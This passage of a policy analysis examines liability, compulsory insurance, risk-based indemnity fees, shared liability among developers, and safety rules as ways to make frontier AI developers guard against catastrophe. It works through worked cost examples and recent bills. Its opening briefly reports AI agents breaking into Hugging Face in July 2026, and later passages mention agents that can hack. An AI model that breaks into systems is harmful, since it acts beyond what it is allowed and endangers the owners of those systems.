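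Near misses are especially hard to classify. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did not cause a catastrophe, but lawyers could argue for years about whether they easily could have.

Fixed thresholds would be simpler. The *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for state legislatures by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, covers harm that kills at least 100 people, seriously injures or sickens at least 500, does more than $1 billion of property damage or significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. The numerical tests count losses from one developer's models over twelve months. A court can apply them without guessing what might have happened, but they leave out near misses, which Trout wants to include.

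Only Congress could enact Trout's full design nationwide, because exclusivity and the cap take away claims that victims now have under state law. An agency could at most impose the insurance requirement.

### A government indemnity with a fee based on risk

Some AI risks may be too large for any insurer to cover, and after human extinction nobody would be left to pay or receive compensation. In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) criticizes Weil's punitive damages as a remedy for such risks. He doubts that they are constitutional and thinks they send developers such a noisy signal that hiring good lawyers might look like a less risky investment than improving safety. He proposes instead that the government indemnify developers, taking over their liability for these disasters, and charge them for this in advance.

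Every developer that trained a model above a set amount of "effective compute" would have to join. Effective compute is the number of calculations used in training, multiplied by a factor for improvements in algorithms. The developer would pay a fee for each training run, based on the expected harm. In the example, with one run a year, the fee would be $1 billion. A $200 million safety measure that halved the risk would cut the fee to $500 million, so the developer would adopt it. What the developer could afford to pay afterwards would not limit this incentive, because the fee depends on the size of the possible harm.

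Trout gives no figure or limit for what the government would pay. He argues that the government is already exposed to such costs, since no government can credibly promise to refuse help to disaster victims or to let a vital industry collapse. The fee would collect some of that money in advance. Trout acknowledges that the indemnity is worthless for extinction, where the fee works only as a tax on risk.

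Weil's objection to such a tax is that nobody can measure the risk well enough to set it. Trout would have a government agency estimate the harm from each kind of disaster and a regular survey of experts, including the developers themselves, estimate the probabilities. To encourage honest answers, he would pay respondents according to the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Respondents choose an answer and also predict how others will respond. The main part of the score for an answer is

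log(actual share of respondents choosing it / average predicted share).

If 30 percent of respondents choose "1 in 100" when the average prediction was 15 percent, that answer is twice as common as predicted and earns a positive score. An answer that 40 percent choose when the average prediction was 60 percent earns a negative score. People tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think, so those who believe the chance is 1 in 100 will usually predict a larger share for that answer than other respondents do. They can therefore expect their honest answer to be more common than the average prediction. Answering honestly is each respondent's best strategy if enough of the others do the same.

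Developers have a reason to understate the risk, since doing so would lower their fees. Trout would make the survey payments large enough to outweigh that incentive, or ignore a developer's answers when setting that developer's own fee. He would also make independent experts the great majority of respondents, fine collusion and reward whistleblowers. But a developer whose answers don't affect its own fee would be tempted to exaggerate the danger to raise its competitors' fees.

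The survey can get experts to answer honestly, but it can't give them knowledge they lack. In the earlier example, one group of experts would honestly support a fee of $100 million and the other a fee of $10 billion. The average would be about $5 billion, enough to stop some projects that the first group considers safe.

The fee may also fail to reward the right precautions. Trout criticizes the old nuclear indemnity fees because they depended only on a plant's maximum power, which gave operators no reason to improve anything else. Yet he recommends a fee that varies with effective compute, and his sample survey question asks about a model "trained on compute *x*", not about a particular company's model. Such a fee would encourage developers to train smaller models but give each developer little reason to buy the safety measure. To reward precautions, the survey would have to ask about each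 developer's, and respondents would need information that developers now keep secret.

Trout would spend part of the fees on safety research, which helps every developer but which each would prefer the others to fund. Under his matching formula, known as quadratic financing, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its private contributions. A project that receives $4 million from one developer gets no public money, while one that receives $1 million from each of four developers gets $12 million in public money, for a total of $16 million. A firm could exploit the formula by pretending to be several donors, so the program would have to check for fraud as well as collusion.

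The government would have a financial reason to monitor developers, though its officials would not lose their own money if they monitored poorly. Congress would have to create the program, because an agency cannot impose such a charge or promise unlimited federal payments on its own. Under Circular A-4, the fees would be transfers. If the fees led the developer to adopt the safety measure, the net benefit would be $300 million a year, less the cost of the surveys and administration.

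### Making competitors share the loss

*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) proposes that if a developer caused a catastrophe and could not pay all the damages, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. This is a retrospective assessment, a charge on every member of an industry after one member's accident. The proposal is modeled on state guaranty associations, which charge the other insurers in a state to pay a failed insurer's policyholders.

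Suppose five developers each have $100 billion in reachable assets. The table shows who would bear a $1 trillion loss under each design if the government offered no other relief.

| Who bears the loss (invented figures) | Liability alone | $200 billion cap, insured | Government indemnity | Shared liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible developer | $100 billion | Premiums only | Fees only | $100 billion |
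| Insurer | None | $200 billion | None | None |
| Other developers | None | None | None | $400 billion |
| Government | None | None | Whatever Congress promises | None |
| Victims | $900 billion | $800 billion | The remainder | $500 billion |

Under shared liability, victims receive five times as much as under liability alone, but all five developers go bankrupt. The payout would still fall far short of the losses from the worst disasters. Friedman cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States $16 trillion, about 32 times the five developers' combined assets.

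The effect on safety depends on whether the developers cooperate. Suppose each has a separate 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of causing the catastrophe and could halve it for $200 million a year. A developer that acted alone would save only $50 million in expected payments, the same as under liability alone, so it would not adopt the measure, even though its four competitors would together save another $200 million. If all five adopted it, each would save $50 million on its own accidents and $200 million on the others', leaving each $50 million a year better off after the cost of the measure. But each would gain even more if the others adopted the measure and it did not.

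Friedman's *Turning Rivals into Watchdogs* describes the existing race between developers as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each cuts corners because it cannot trust the others to be careful. Sharing the losses does not end the dilemma, but it gives developers a reason to negotiate their way out. They could agree on safety standards and outside audits, share safety tools, or form a mutual insurer that offered more cover to members with better precautions. Each would also have to let the others check its compliance, which might mean showing unreleased models to competitors.

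Friedman's main safeguard against careless developers taking advantage of careful ones is an exhaustion threshold. Competitors pay nothing until the developer responsible for the harm has spent all it can, so sharing liability doesn't weaken that developer's incentive to take care. But he worries that bankruptcy could destroy a firm close to a safety breakthrough or deliver its technology to someone less scrupulous, so he also considers making competitors pay early enough for the firm to survive. If they started paying after the first $50 billion, the safety measure would save the developer in the example only $25 million a year. To restore some of the incentive, he suggests treating the competitors' payments as loans that the developer must repay.

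Friedman also points out that the public already bears the cost when careless developers cannot pay for the harm they cause. Shifting that cost to their competitors places it on firms that understand the technology and have some influence over the industry. This seems right, but careful developers may still pay too much. Friedman would divide the bill by each firm's risk, estimated from inputs such as computing power, model size and AI revenue. None of these would change if a developer adopted the safety measure, so a large, careful developer could owe more than a small, reckless one unless the formula also used evidence from audits.

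Agreements among competitors also create a risk of collusion. The developers could use a safety standard to delay products, keep prices up or exclude newcomers. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably be legal under antitrust law, but he would accept an explicit exemption from Congress. Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who supports holding developers liable, rejected an exemption at a hearing on 30 September 2026. "No to them colluding any further," he said, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. A narrower exemption could cover audits and safety research but not prices or release dates, though it would then exclude agreements to delay a dangerous model, which are among the more useful ones developers might negotiate.

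Shared liability might also favor large firms, because a small developer could go bankrupt paying for a large firm's accident, and that risk might deter investors. Basing shares on revenue and computing power would protect small firms better than equal shares, but would have the inaccuracy just described.

Friedman's plan requires a statute that defines the members, the trigger and the formula for dividing the bill. It also depends on the underlying tort law. If victims could rarely prove that the first developer was liable, its competitors would face little risk of having to pay a share.

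### Proposals in Congress and the states

Published accounts of the main US proposals of 2025 and 2026 mention no requirement that frontier developers hold insurance. Some of the proposals are still drafts, and a requirement could appear in details that these accounts omit. For now, an agency analyzing compulsory insurance would have to choose the amount of coverage and the trigger itself.

The Trump administration favors liability under existing law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks argue that it would work better than new rules, according to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026). Eastland also notes that the law has not settled whether developers or the businesses using their models must pay. Trout's exclusive liability would settle that question.

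Several proposals in Congress would change that law. In October 2026 Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. It would make developers civilly and criminally liable if they failed to take reasonable precautions when they knew or had reason to know that an agent could hack. On 7 October a House Democrat circulated a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers (Grande 2026, *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*).

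Other proposals rely mainly on oversight. Senate negotiators were discussing a measure that would require developers to take reasonable precautions and government auditors to test their products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), which said the measure was unlikely to become law. The main parts of the House's FRONTIER Act are transparency reports, independent audits, incident reporting, emergency powers and limits on state law, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*.

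Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) observe in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that California's 2025 transparency law, S.B. 53, does not focus on liability. A New York bill, A8833, would make developers of large models strictly liable for certain injuries to people who were not using the models. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* (2025) lists the bill as in committee since January 2026.

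The Future of Life Institute's model bill goes further than the New York bill in sharing liability among developers. If one frontier developer built a model and another modified it, victims could collect the full damages from either. The bill also voids contracts that would make customers reimburse the developer. But it has no cap and no insurance requirement, and it does not make competitors liable for a model they had no part in. In the example, where one developer built the model alone, the safety measure would still save that developer only $50 million a year, a quarter of what the measure costs.

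## The cases for safety rules first and for limits on liability

Liability, compulsory insurance and risk fees all leave developers to choose their own precautions. Some critics of this approach think the prospect of paying later is too weak to prevent a catastrophe, so the government should set the main safety requirements in advance. Others think developers face too much liability, or soon will, and want the law to limit it.

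Safety rules have support inside the AI industry. In a June 2026 essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would test models above a set threshold of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed.

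### Shavell's four tests

The usual framework for choosing between rules and liability comes from the economist Steven Shavell. *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1983), published in a law journal in 1984, compares the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer could pay in full, whether the injurer might escape suit, and what each system costs to run.

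Liability works better than regulation when firms know more than regulators about the danger and how to reduce it. Developers know far more than any agency about how they train and test their models. California's Chamber of Commerce, opposing an early version of a state bill on AI audits, doubted that a seven-member commission could ever have the expertise to set standards for so many uses of AI. The Chamber represents businesses that would prefer lighter rules, but regulators do lack expertise. A government may still know more about some things, such as which terrorist groups are seeking a pathogen, or what went wrong at several developers that don't share information with each other. Nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe. By this test, liability is better for choosing precautions but not for judging how large the risk is.

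The second test favors rules for the catastrophe in the example, where the safety measure would save the judgment-proof developer only $50 million a year. The test gives no reason to prefer a rule for a $1 billion accident, which the developer could pay for.

Injurers can also escape suit, because victims may not know who hurt them, may lack proof or may decide that suing isn't worth the trouble. *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts* (Rose-Ackerman 1994) cites research on California hospitals in 1974, which found that at most one in ten patients injured by negligent care filed a claim and that 40 percent of claims led to payment. At those rates, at most 4 percent of the injuries led to payment. Victims of an AI catastrophe would have much larger losses and more reason to sue, but those harmed by a criminal's misuse of a model would struggle to prove that the model made the difference.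 If these victims had an even chance of winning, the developer's $50 million saving would fall to $25 million. The test favors rules for misuse, but its result is less clear for a model that acts by itself and leaves records of its actions.

Liability is cheaper to administer than regulation because courts act only after someone is hurt, while a regulator needs staff every year. Rose-Ackerman, drawing on Shavell's later work, thinks tort law is better suited to very unlikely events for this reason. If lawsuits after the catastrophe would use $10 billion in legal costs, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 1,000 a year, the expected legal cost is $10 million a year. An agency that inspects developers might cost $100 million a year (the $10 billion and $100 million figures are invented). But the agency could get the safety measure adopted, which liability alone could not do, and the net benefit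 would be $200 million a year after the agency's own costs.

Shavell concludes that the law should directly constrain, in important ways, activities that pose significant hazards to health or the environment. AI development that risks catastrophe seems to be such an activity, mainly because the harm could far exceed the developer's assets. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), Shavell finds that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone, because regulators lack knowledge and firms may escape paying for the harm they cause.

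### How a rule can strengthen negligence

There is a reason to combine rules with negligence even if the firm can pay in full and victims always sue. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, start from the fact that a firm must guess how much care a court will later require. Let C(x) be the cost of taking care *x*, A(x) the expected harm, and R(x) the probability that a court would find *x* too little. The best level of care for society, *x\**, minimizes C(x) + A(x), but the firm minimizes

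C(x) + R(x) × A(x).

The uncertainty has two opposite effects. Because R(x) is less than 1, the firm expects to escape paying for some of the harm, so it has less reason to prevent it. But extra care also lowers R(x), and a firm anxious to avoid a finding of negligence may take more care than is worthwhile. In the working-paper version, Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) show that the firm takes too little care if

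C′(x\*) × [1 − R(x\*)] > A(x\*) × q(x\*),

where C′(x\*) is the cost of slightly more care at the best level, and q(x\*) measures how likely the court's standard is to lie close to that level. When the firm has very little idea what a court will require, q(x\*) is small and the firm takes too little care. When it has a fairly good idea, it takes too much. The working paper gives genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of great uncertainty. Frontier AI seems to fit the same description.

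A minimum safety rule changes the developer's guess about how much care a court will require, because the developer can assume that no court will accept less than the rule does. Suppose the safety measure in the example also comes in a basic version, which costs $100 million a year and cuts expected harm from $1 billion to $800 million. The developer thinks a court has an 85 percent chance of requiring neither version, a 5 percent chance of requiring the basic one, and a 10 percent chance of requiring the full one. Assume for now that the developer could pay the whole trillion dollars.

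| Developer's choice (invented figures, per year) | Cost of care | Expected harm | Developer's expected cost, no rule | Developer's expected cost, basic version required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither version | None | $1,000 million | $150 million | Illegal |
| Basic version | $100 million | $800 million | $180 million | $633 million |
| Full measure | $200 million | $500 million | $200 million | $200 million |

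Without a rule, the developer does nothing. A rule requiring the basic version eliminates the 85 percent possibility and leaves two-to-one odds that a court would require the full measure. The developer would then expect to pay $533 million in damages if it stopped at the basic version, so it adopts the full measure. For this reason, Kolstad and his co-authors conclude that an agency should generally set its rule below the best level of care when courts can demand more.

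The conclusion does not hold for a developer that cannot pay the full damages. If its assets are $100 billion, its expected damages under the basic version fall to $53 million. Its total cost is then $153 million, less than the $200 million cost of the full measure, so it adopts only the basic version. The agency would have to require the full measure to get it adopted.

The result also depends on what the developer infers from the rule. If the developer takes it as a sign that the basic version is enough, the threat of liability would add little. Ewerhart and Schmitz (1998), in a comment on *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, point out that the original argument needs one more assumption, though a mild one. If fear of lawsuits already makes firms too careful, a minimum rule makes them even more so. The mechanism does not operate under the strict liability that Weil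 proposes, because the court sets no standard of care for the developer to guess.

Liability can also help enforce rules. Rose-Ackerman cites a study of custom woodworking firms, which mostly obeyed workplace-safety standards even though inspectors enforced them weakly. Its author suspected that the firms feared larger tort judgments if they broke the standards. But Rose-Ackerman argues that liability should not be added to a fee that already charges a firm for the harm it risks. In the example, a developer that paid a $1 billion annual fee and remained liable would pay twice for part of the same risk.

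### When no one is left to sue

The case for advance rules is strongest for a catastrophe that kills everyone or destroys civilization. Liability influences developers only because they expect a court to make them pay later. After human extinction there would be no plaintiffs, courts, insurers or defendants, so the expected payment is zero however strict the law is. Kolstad and his co-authors suggest that rules might be used without liability when a successful suit is impossible, though they had in mind harms so new that their consequences are unclear but might be catastrophic.

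A break-even calculation shows how much this omission matters. At $10 million per death, the loss of the roughly 340 million people in the United States alone would come to about $3,400 trillion. A $200 million safety measure would break even if it lowered the yearly chance of extinction by 1 in 17 million. The calculation is crude because estimates of the value of preventing a death come from small risks to individuals. It also leaves out future generations and people abroad. Still, a very small reduction in the chance of extinction could justify a rule, while liability would give the developer no reason to seek that reduction.

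Developers would also die in an extinction, which gives them a strong personal reason for caution. But their own lives are a tiny share of the total loss, and they may think the danger is remote. Liability for smaller accidents could also lead them to take precautions that happen to lower the chance of extinction. Weil's punitive damages and Trout's risk fee are both meant to charge for that chance before an extinction occurs.

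A safety rule can be enforced before a catastrophe, but it works only if the regulator knows which precautions prevent the catastrophe and developers comply. An American rule also may not bind a foreign developer. Liability cannot be enforced after human extinction, so some measure must take effect beforehand, but it could be a rule, a fee or a penalty for an earlier accident.

### Why some would limit liability

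Those who want less liability often argue first that it can discourage research. A developer that cannot predict what it might owe may drop a useful project or keep a model private. The concern is greatest for open release, in which a company publishes a model so that anyone can run and modify it. The company usually earns nothing from those copies and cannot monitor how people use them, yet it could be sued over any of them. But it also cannot withdraw a model that proves dangerous, which is a reason for caution.

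Vaccine makers provide a historical example. In April 1976 Congress authorized $135 million for mass immunization against swine flu, but the program stalled because the manufacturers could not get comprehensive liability insurance, as Epstein recounts in *Products Liability*. They feared suits by people who would claim that nobody had warned them of side effects. Congress resolved the problem by having injured people bring those claims against the federal government instead of the manufacturers.

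The broader evidence is mixed. Viscusi and Moore, whose work Rose-Ackerman summarizes, found that companies did more research and development as expected liability rose from low to moderate levels, and less only when it was very high. One likely reason for the increase is that liability encourages research into safer products. The data came from established manufacturing industries, so the study cannot show where liability for frontier AI would fall in that range. It could well be very high under a law that exposed developers to claims of hundreds of billions of dollars.

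Limits on liability might also correct for benefits that developers do not capture. Suppose a new model would be worth $1 billion a year to society, including $300 million in profit for its developer, and would cause $500 million a year in expected harm. Releasing it would benefit society by $500 million a year, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would lose $200 million a year and so would not release it. Weil proposes an open subsidy instead. That seems right, because a limit on liability works as a subsidy that grows with the harm, so a dangerous model with few public benefits would receive more help than a safe model with many.

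Litigation is also expensive, and under Circular A-4 its costs are real losses rather than transfers. Ausness (1996) argues in *The Case for a "Strong" Regulatory Compliance Defense* that agencies can regulate product safety more cheaply and effectively than tort law. He would make manufacturers immune from most product claims if they met reasonably adequate federal safety standards, but victims could still challenge a standard as obsolete or too weak. Most courts now treat compliance only as evidence because they view federal standards as a minimum.

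In the earlier table, a rule requiring the basic version worked because a court might demand more. If compliance gave complete immunity under Ausness's defense, the developer would adopt the basic version and stop there. The agency would then have to require the best level of care from the start, which takes knowledge that Shavell's first test suggests it lacks.

The remaining argument is that misuse is the user's act. This is persuasive when the user is a business that can take precautions and pay damages, such as the power company that lets a model run its grid, but weaker when the user is a terrorist, who would probably ignore the threat of a lawsuit and could not pay. In that case, the developer may be the only party that can prevent the harm and has money to lose.

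### Shields and safe harbors in 2025 and 2026

A liability shield blocks certain claims, while a safe harbor protects a firm that meets stated conditions. The most direct recent proposal to limit liability for catastrophic harm is Illinois Senate Bill 3444. State Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced it on 4 February 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI backs Illinois bill shielding AI firms from mass casualty liability* (2026). Under the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026), a frontier developer would not be liable for "critical harms" if it did not cause them intentionally or recklessly and it published safety and transparency reports.

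Quartz (2026) reports that the bill's critical harms include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, at least $1 billion in property damage, and a bad actor's use of AI to develop a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill covers models trained with more than $100 million of computing. OpenAI supported it in April, saying that such approaches focus on reducing serious harm from the most advanced systems.

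In the example, the bill would cut the developer's expected payment for the catastrophe from $100 million a year to zero if omitting the safety measure was careless but not reckless. The developer would then lose the $50 million saving from adopting the measure. The change is small because the developer's limited assets already keep it from paying for most of the expected harm.

The bill would have a larger effect on accidents that developers can afford. The shield would cover an accident that did $1 billion of property damage, so the bill would remove many of the cases in which Weil wants courts to make developers pay for the risk of a worse accident. It would also create an odd threshold, because a careless developer could owe damages for seriously injuring 99 people but nothing for seriously injuring 100.

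Experts told Fortune (2026) in April that the bill was unlikely to pass and was markedly weak on corporate responsibility for catastrophes. Anthropic supported a rival plan based on safety rules, incident reports and outside audits, according to Hoodline's *Springfield Showdown* (2026). Both companies later backed another Illinois bill, SB 315, which requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and hire independent auditors every year. The legislature passed it in May, and by July the governor had signaled that he would sign it, according to the California committee's analysis.

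California considered a safe harbor and then dropped it. An earlier version of Senate Bill 813 would have let private organizations certify AI systems and given developers of certified systems a presumption of reasonable care, according to the bill tracker LegiPlex. Governor Newsom signed a different version on 9 September 2026. That law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set criteria by January 2028 for recognizing expert auditors, but it does not require developers to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a recognized standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action", so courts can still demand more care than the auditors did. Failing to meet a standard does not by itself create liability.

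The federal RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Republican, introduced in June 2025, has a narrower purpose. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors made when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI to serve their clients. Developers would have to publish information about how their models work and where they fail, and would lose the protection if they acted recklessly. This approach relies on trained professionals to catch mistakes, which is reasonable for a misread scan but has little bearing on an epidemic or a blackout that injures strangers.

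### The facts in dispute

The choice among these positions depends heavily on how much a developer could pay after a catastrophe. If the assets a court could reach came close to the likely harm, ordinary liability would give the developer most of the incentive it needs to take care, and the argument for putting rules first would be much weaker. If those assets fell far short, the choice would depend largely on whether insurers would cover the gap at a price developers could afford, and whether insurers could tell careful developers from careless ones.

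For liability to work, investigators must also be able to trace the harm to a model, and victims must be able to prove their case. Weil's version works only if there are warning accidents that share causes with the catastrophe. Rules require a regulator that can identify effective precautions, keep them up to date and check that developers follow them. The case for shields depends on how far liability would prevent valuable research and open release, and the evidence from manufacturing is only a rough guide to that effect in AI.

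## Whether AI developers could pay for a catastrophe

How much care liability induces depends on how much the developer stands to lose. Let *H* be the harm from a catastrophe, *A* the developer's reachable assets, and *d* the amount by which a precaution lowers the yearly chance of the catastrophe. The precaution saves society *d* × *H* a year. If *A* is less than *H*, it saves the developer only *d* × *A*, because a court can take everything the developer has but no more. A precaution that costs *c* a year is therefore worthwhile for society when

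*c* < *d* × *H*,

but the developer gains from it only when

*c* < *d* × *A*.

In the shared example, *d* is 1 in 2,000, so the safety measure is worth $500 million a year to society and $50 million to the developer. It costs $200 million, so the developer declines it. The developer would break even if its exposure were $400 billion, which is the cost divided by *d*. The developer would also decline any other measure that halved the risk for between $50 million and $500 million a year.

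Limited assets also affect what a developer chooses to build. Because the developer bears only $100 million of the $1 billion in expected yearly harm, it would release a model that earned it $300 million a year even if the model benefited no one else.

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell 1986) illustrates both effects with an electric utility that has $100 million in assets. The utility might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, and then spend too little on its safety.

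Shavell found the problem less severe under negligence than under strict liability. Under strict liability, the safety measure only lowers the developer's chance of having to pay, whereas under negligence it removes liability altogether if the court regards it as reasonable care. The developer would then avoid an expected $100 million a year in liability instead of $50 million, so it would adopt the measure once its assets reached $200 billion, half the level needed under strict liability. For developers with assets between $200 billion and $400 billion, this favors negligence over the strict liability Weil prefers, but only if developers know what courts will demand and victims can prove a breach.

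### Why developers would not insure themselves

A firm that cannot pay for the harm it might cause also has little reason to insure against it. Shavell gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might owe $100,000. If he insures the whole amount, 70% of his premium pays for losses that would otherwise fall on the victim. For the hypothetical developer, the share would be 90%.

In Shavell's model, someone who cares only about average gains and losses buys no liability insurance if the harm he could cause exceeds his assets. Someone who dislikes risk also buys none if his assets are below a certain level. Above that level, he buys full coverage if the insurer can observe how careful he is, and partial coverage if it cannot. Large companies are usually closer to the first type, so a developer would probably not choose to insure against a trillion-dollar loss, even at a fair price.

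### When compulsory insurance helps

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, asks whether the law should require insurance for people who could not pay for the harm they might cause. Take someone with $100,000 who has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, he expects to pay $1,000. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover, he pays a premium of $5,000, which may persuade him to give up an activity whose risks outweigh its benefits. If the insurer can observe how much care he takes, lowering the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points also saves him $500 in premiums, compared with $100 if he were uninsured.

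Insurance usually makes an injurer less careful if the insurer cannot observe his care. The policy may protect assets he would otherwise lose, and the premium leaves him with less to lose. Shavell concludes that compulsory insurance may then be worse than no requirement.

The usual legal rule, which Shavell adopts, lets people count their own assets toward the required amount, so someone whose assets meet the requirement buys no insurance. The table applies this rule to the developer with $100 billion in assets, ignoring premium loading and the small effect of the premium on those assets.

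| Requirement (invented figures) | Victims of a $1 trillion catastrophe collect | Developer's yearly saving from the safety measure if the insurer rewards it | Saving if the insurer cannot observe it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $20 billion, own assets count | $100 billion | $50 million | $50 million |
| $20 billion policy, whatever its assets | $120 billion | $60 million | $50 million |
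| $400 billion, own assets count | $400 billion | $200 million | $50 million |
| Policy for the full $1 trillion | $1 trillion | $500 million | None |

Under the usual rule, an insurance mandate for less than the developer's own assets changes nothing. If the law required the developer to buy a policy, a $20 billion mandate would add $20 billion to the sum at stake and $10 million to the saving, but the saving would still be far below the cost of the measure.

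Partial insurance does little to make a developer less careful about preventing a catastrophe, because the developer would still lose everything. It could make the developer less careful about smaller accidents. A $20 billion policy would cover all of a $10 billion accident, and if the developer's premium did not depend on its precautions, it would have little financial reason to prevent one.

A government could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. In Shavell's model, this excludes the people with the fewest assets but does not make the others more careful. Some of the people it excludes would do more good than harm, so the best requirement is always less than the full harm an accident would cause. Companies may respond differently from the individuals in his model, because their owners can put in more capital. Shavell cites work by Pitchford in which owners put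 in more capital and the firm then takes more care.

These results assume that care affects the chance of an accident but not its size. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, study the opposite case, where care affects only the size, and find that the best policy may be to ban judgment-proof people from the activity. A developer gains nothing from making a disaster smaller if the damage would still exceed its assets. The same problem arises with losses above Trout's proposed cap.

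### What the largest developers are worth

Whether real developers resemble the invented one depends on the size of the harm. In his 2025 article, Trout considers a liability of $20 billion, about the most insurance he thinks a single company can buy. He finds it extremely unlikely that this would bankrupt Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft or Amazon, which each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars. Smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere might well go bankrupt.

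It was less clear whether OpenAI and Anthropic could pay. Investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion in March 2025, but one report estimated that it lost $5 billion in 2024. Anthropic's valuation was about $60 billion. Trout thought either company might pay by raising more capital, if investors were not scared off.

Both companies have since grown much larger. In September 2026, OpenAI was seeking to raise at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, up from $852 billion in March, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports*. Anthropic's revenue was running at more than $65 billion a year by the end of July, according to a source cited in Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*. Trout had put it at about $2 billion. A $20 billion judgment would now threaten either company much less.

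Developers would still struggle to pay for larger disasters. Friedman uses Hurricane Katrina, which did an estimated $125 billion of damage, as one benchmark for an AI catastrophe. Alphabet or Meta might be able to pay that over several years, as BP did for the Deepwater Horizon oil spill. The trillion-dollar loss in the example exceeds the net assets that Trout reports for each of the four largest companies.

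### What victims could collect

OpenAI's valuation is larger than the trillion-dollar loss, but victims could not collect anything close to that amount. A private company's valuation is the price per share in a sale of a few new shares, multiplied by the total number of shares. In a $30 billion round at $1.4 trillion, investors would pay cash for about 2 percent of the company, and nobody would have offered to buy the rest at that price. The price also reflects expected future profits, which could fall after a catastrophe if customers left or regulators ordered the company to withdraw its models.

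Much of what would remain is hard to sell. Trout points out that the younger developers' assets consist mostly of algorithms, brands, know-how and skilled staff. California does not enforce non-compete clauses, so the staff could go to a rival. Data centers and chips hold their value better, but a developer may rent them or have borrowed against them.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that a developer's shares are worth $720 billion and it owes $80 billion to lenders who have a claim on its property, so the whole business is worth $800 billion. A catastrophe drives away customers and cuts the value of the business to $200 billion. The lenders take $80 billion of that, and legal costs and other creditors take $20 billion, which leaves $100 billion for the victims, about 14 percent of what the shares were worth the day before. Even if the business kept half its value, the victims would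 get $300 billion, and the safety measure would save the developer $150 million a year in expected damages, less than the measure costs.

The owners, however, lose far more than the victims receive. In this example, lost business alone costs them $600 billion, whether or not anyone sues. Halving a 1-in-1,000 annual chance of that loss is worth $300 million a year, so owners who expected it would adopt the $200 million measure without any liability. Trout makes a related criticism of the basic judgment-proof model for ignoring future profits and other things that managers and owners would lose in a bankruptcy. An agency should include the owners' motive to avoid these losses in the baseline and credit liability only with what it adds.

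The motive may be weaker than the arithmetic implies. Customers might stay if they blamed a criminal for the catastrophe, or if competitors' models seemed just as dangerous. The owners might also think the chance was much lower than 1 in 1,000. Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem in frontier AI, and puts more weight on overconfidence and the race for market share. He guesses that the heads of OpenAI and xAI would not behave much differently if their companies had to hold $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. But the simple model also predicts no change for the safety measure in the example, because adding $80 billion to the $100 billion at stake would raise the developer's saving to only $90 million.

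A company's legal structure can further reduce what victims collect. Shareholders, including parent companies, do not normally owe a company's debts. If a parent worth $3 trillion kept its AI work in a subsidiary with $10 billion, victims might collect only the $10 billion. The safety measure would then save the subsidiary $5 million a year. Courts sometimes hold a parent liable if victims prove that it abused the subsidiary's separate legal status or contributed to the harm itself. A law could remove the need for this proof by requiring the parent to guarantee the subsidiary's liabilities.

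Borrowing can also leave less for accident victims, because secured lenders are paid first from the property pledged to them. Bankruptcy can take years, and the company keeps spending in the meantime. In Haynes Boone's *A Small Oil Company Polluted Midland's Water Reserve* (2026), the bankruptcy lawyer Kelli Norfleet says of oilfield pollution that there often isn't much money left by the time environmental costs come up.

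### What developers' policies cover now

Developers already carry some insurance, and Trout describes three relevant kinds. Technology errors-and-omissions policies may pay when a faulty product costs a customer money, general liability policies when it injures someone or damages property, and some cyber policies when it makes a data breach worse. Few of these policies mention AI-specific dangers, so insurers have room to dispute claims, although courts tend to read ambiguous wording in the policyholder's favor. Brokers told Trout that existing policies would probably cover most or all of the accidents seen so far, such as false statements by chatbots. This coverage may shrink, because insurers have begun to add exclusions for AI.

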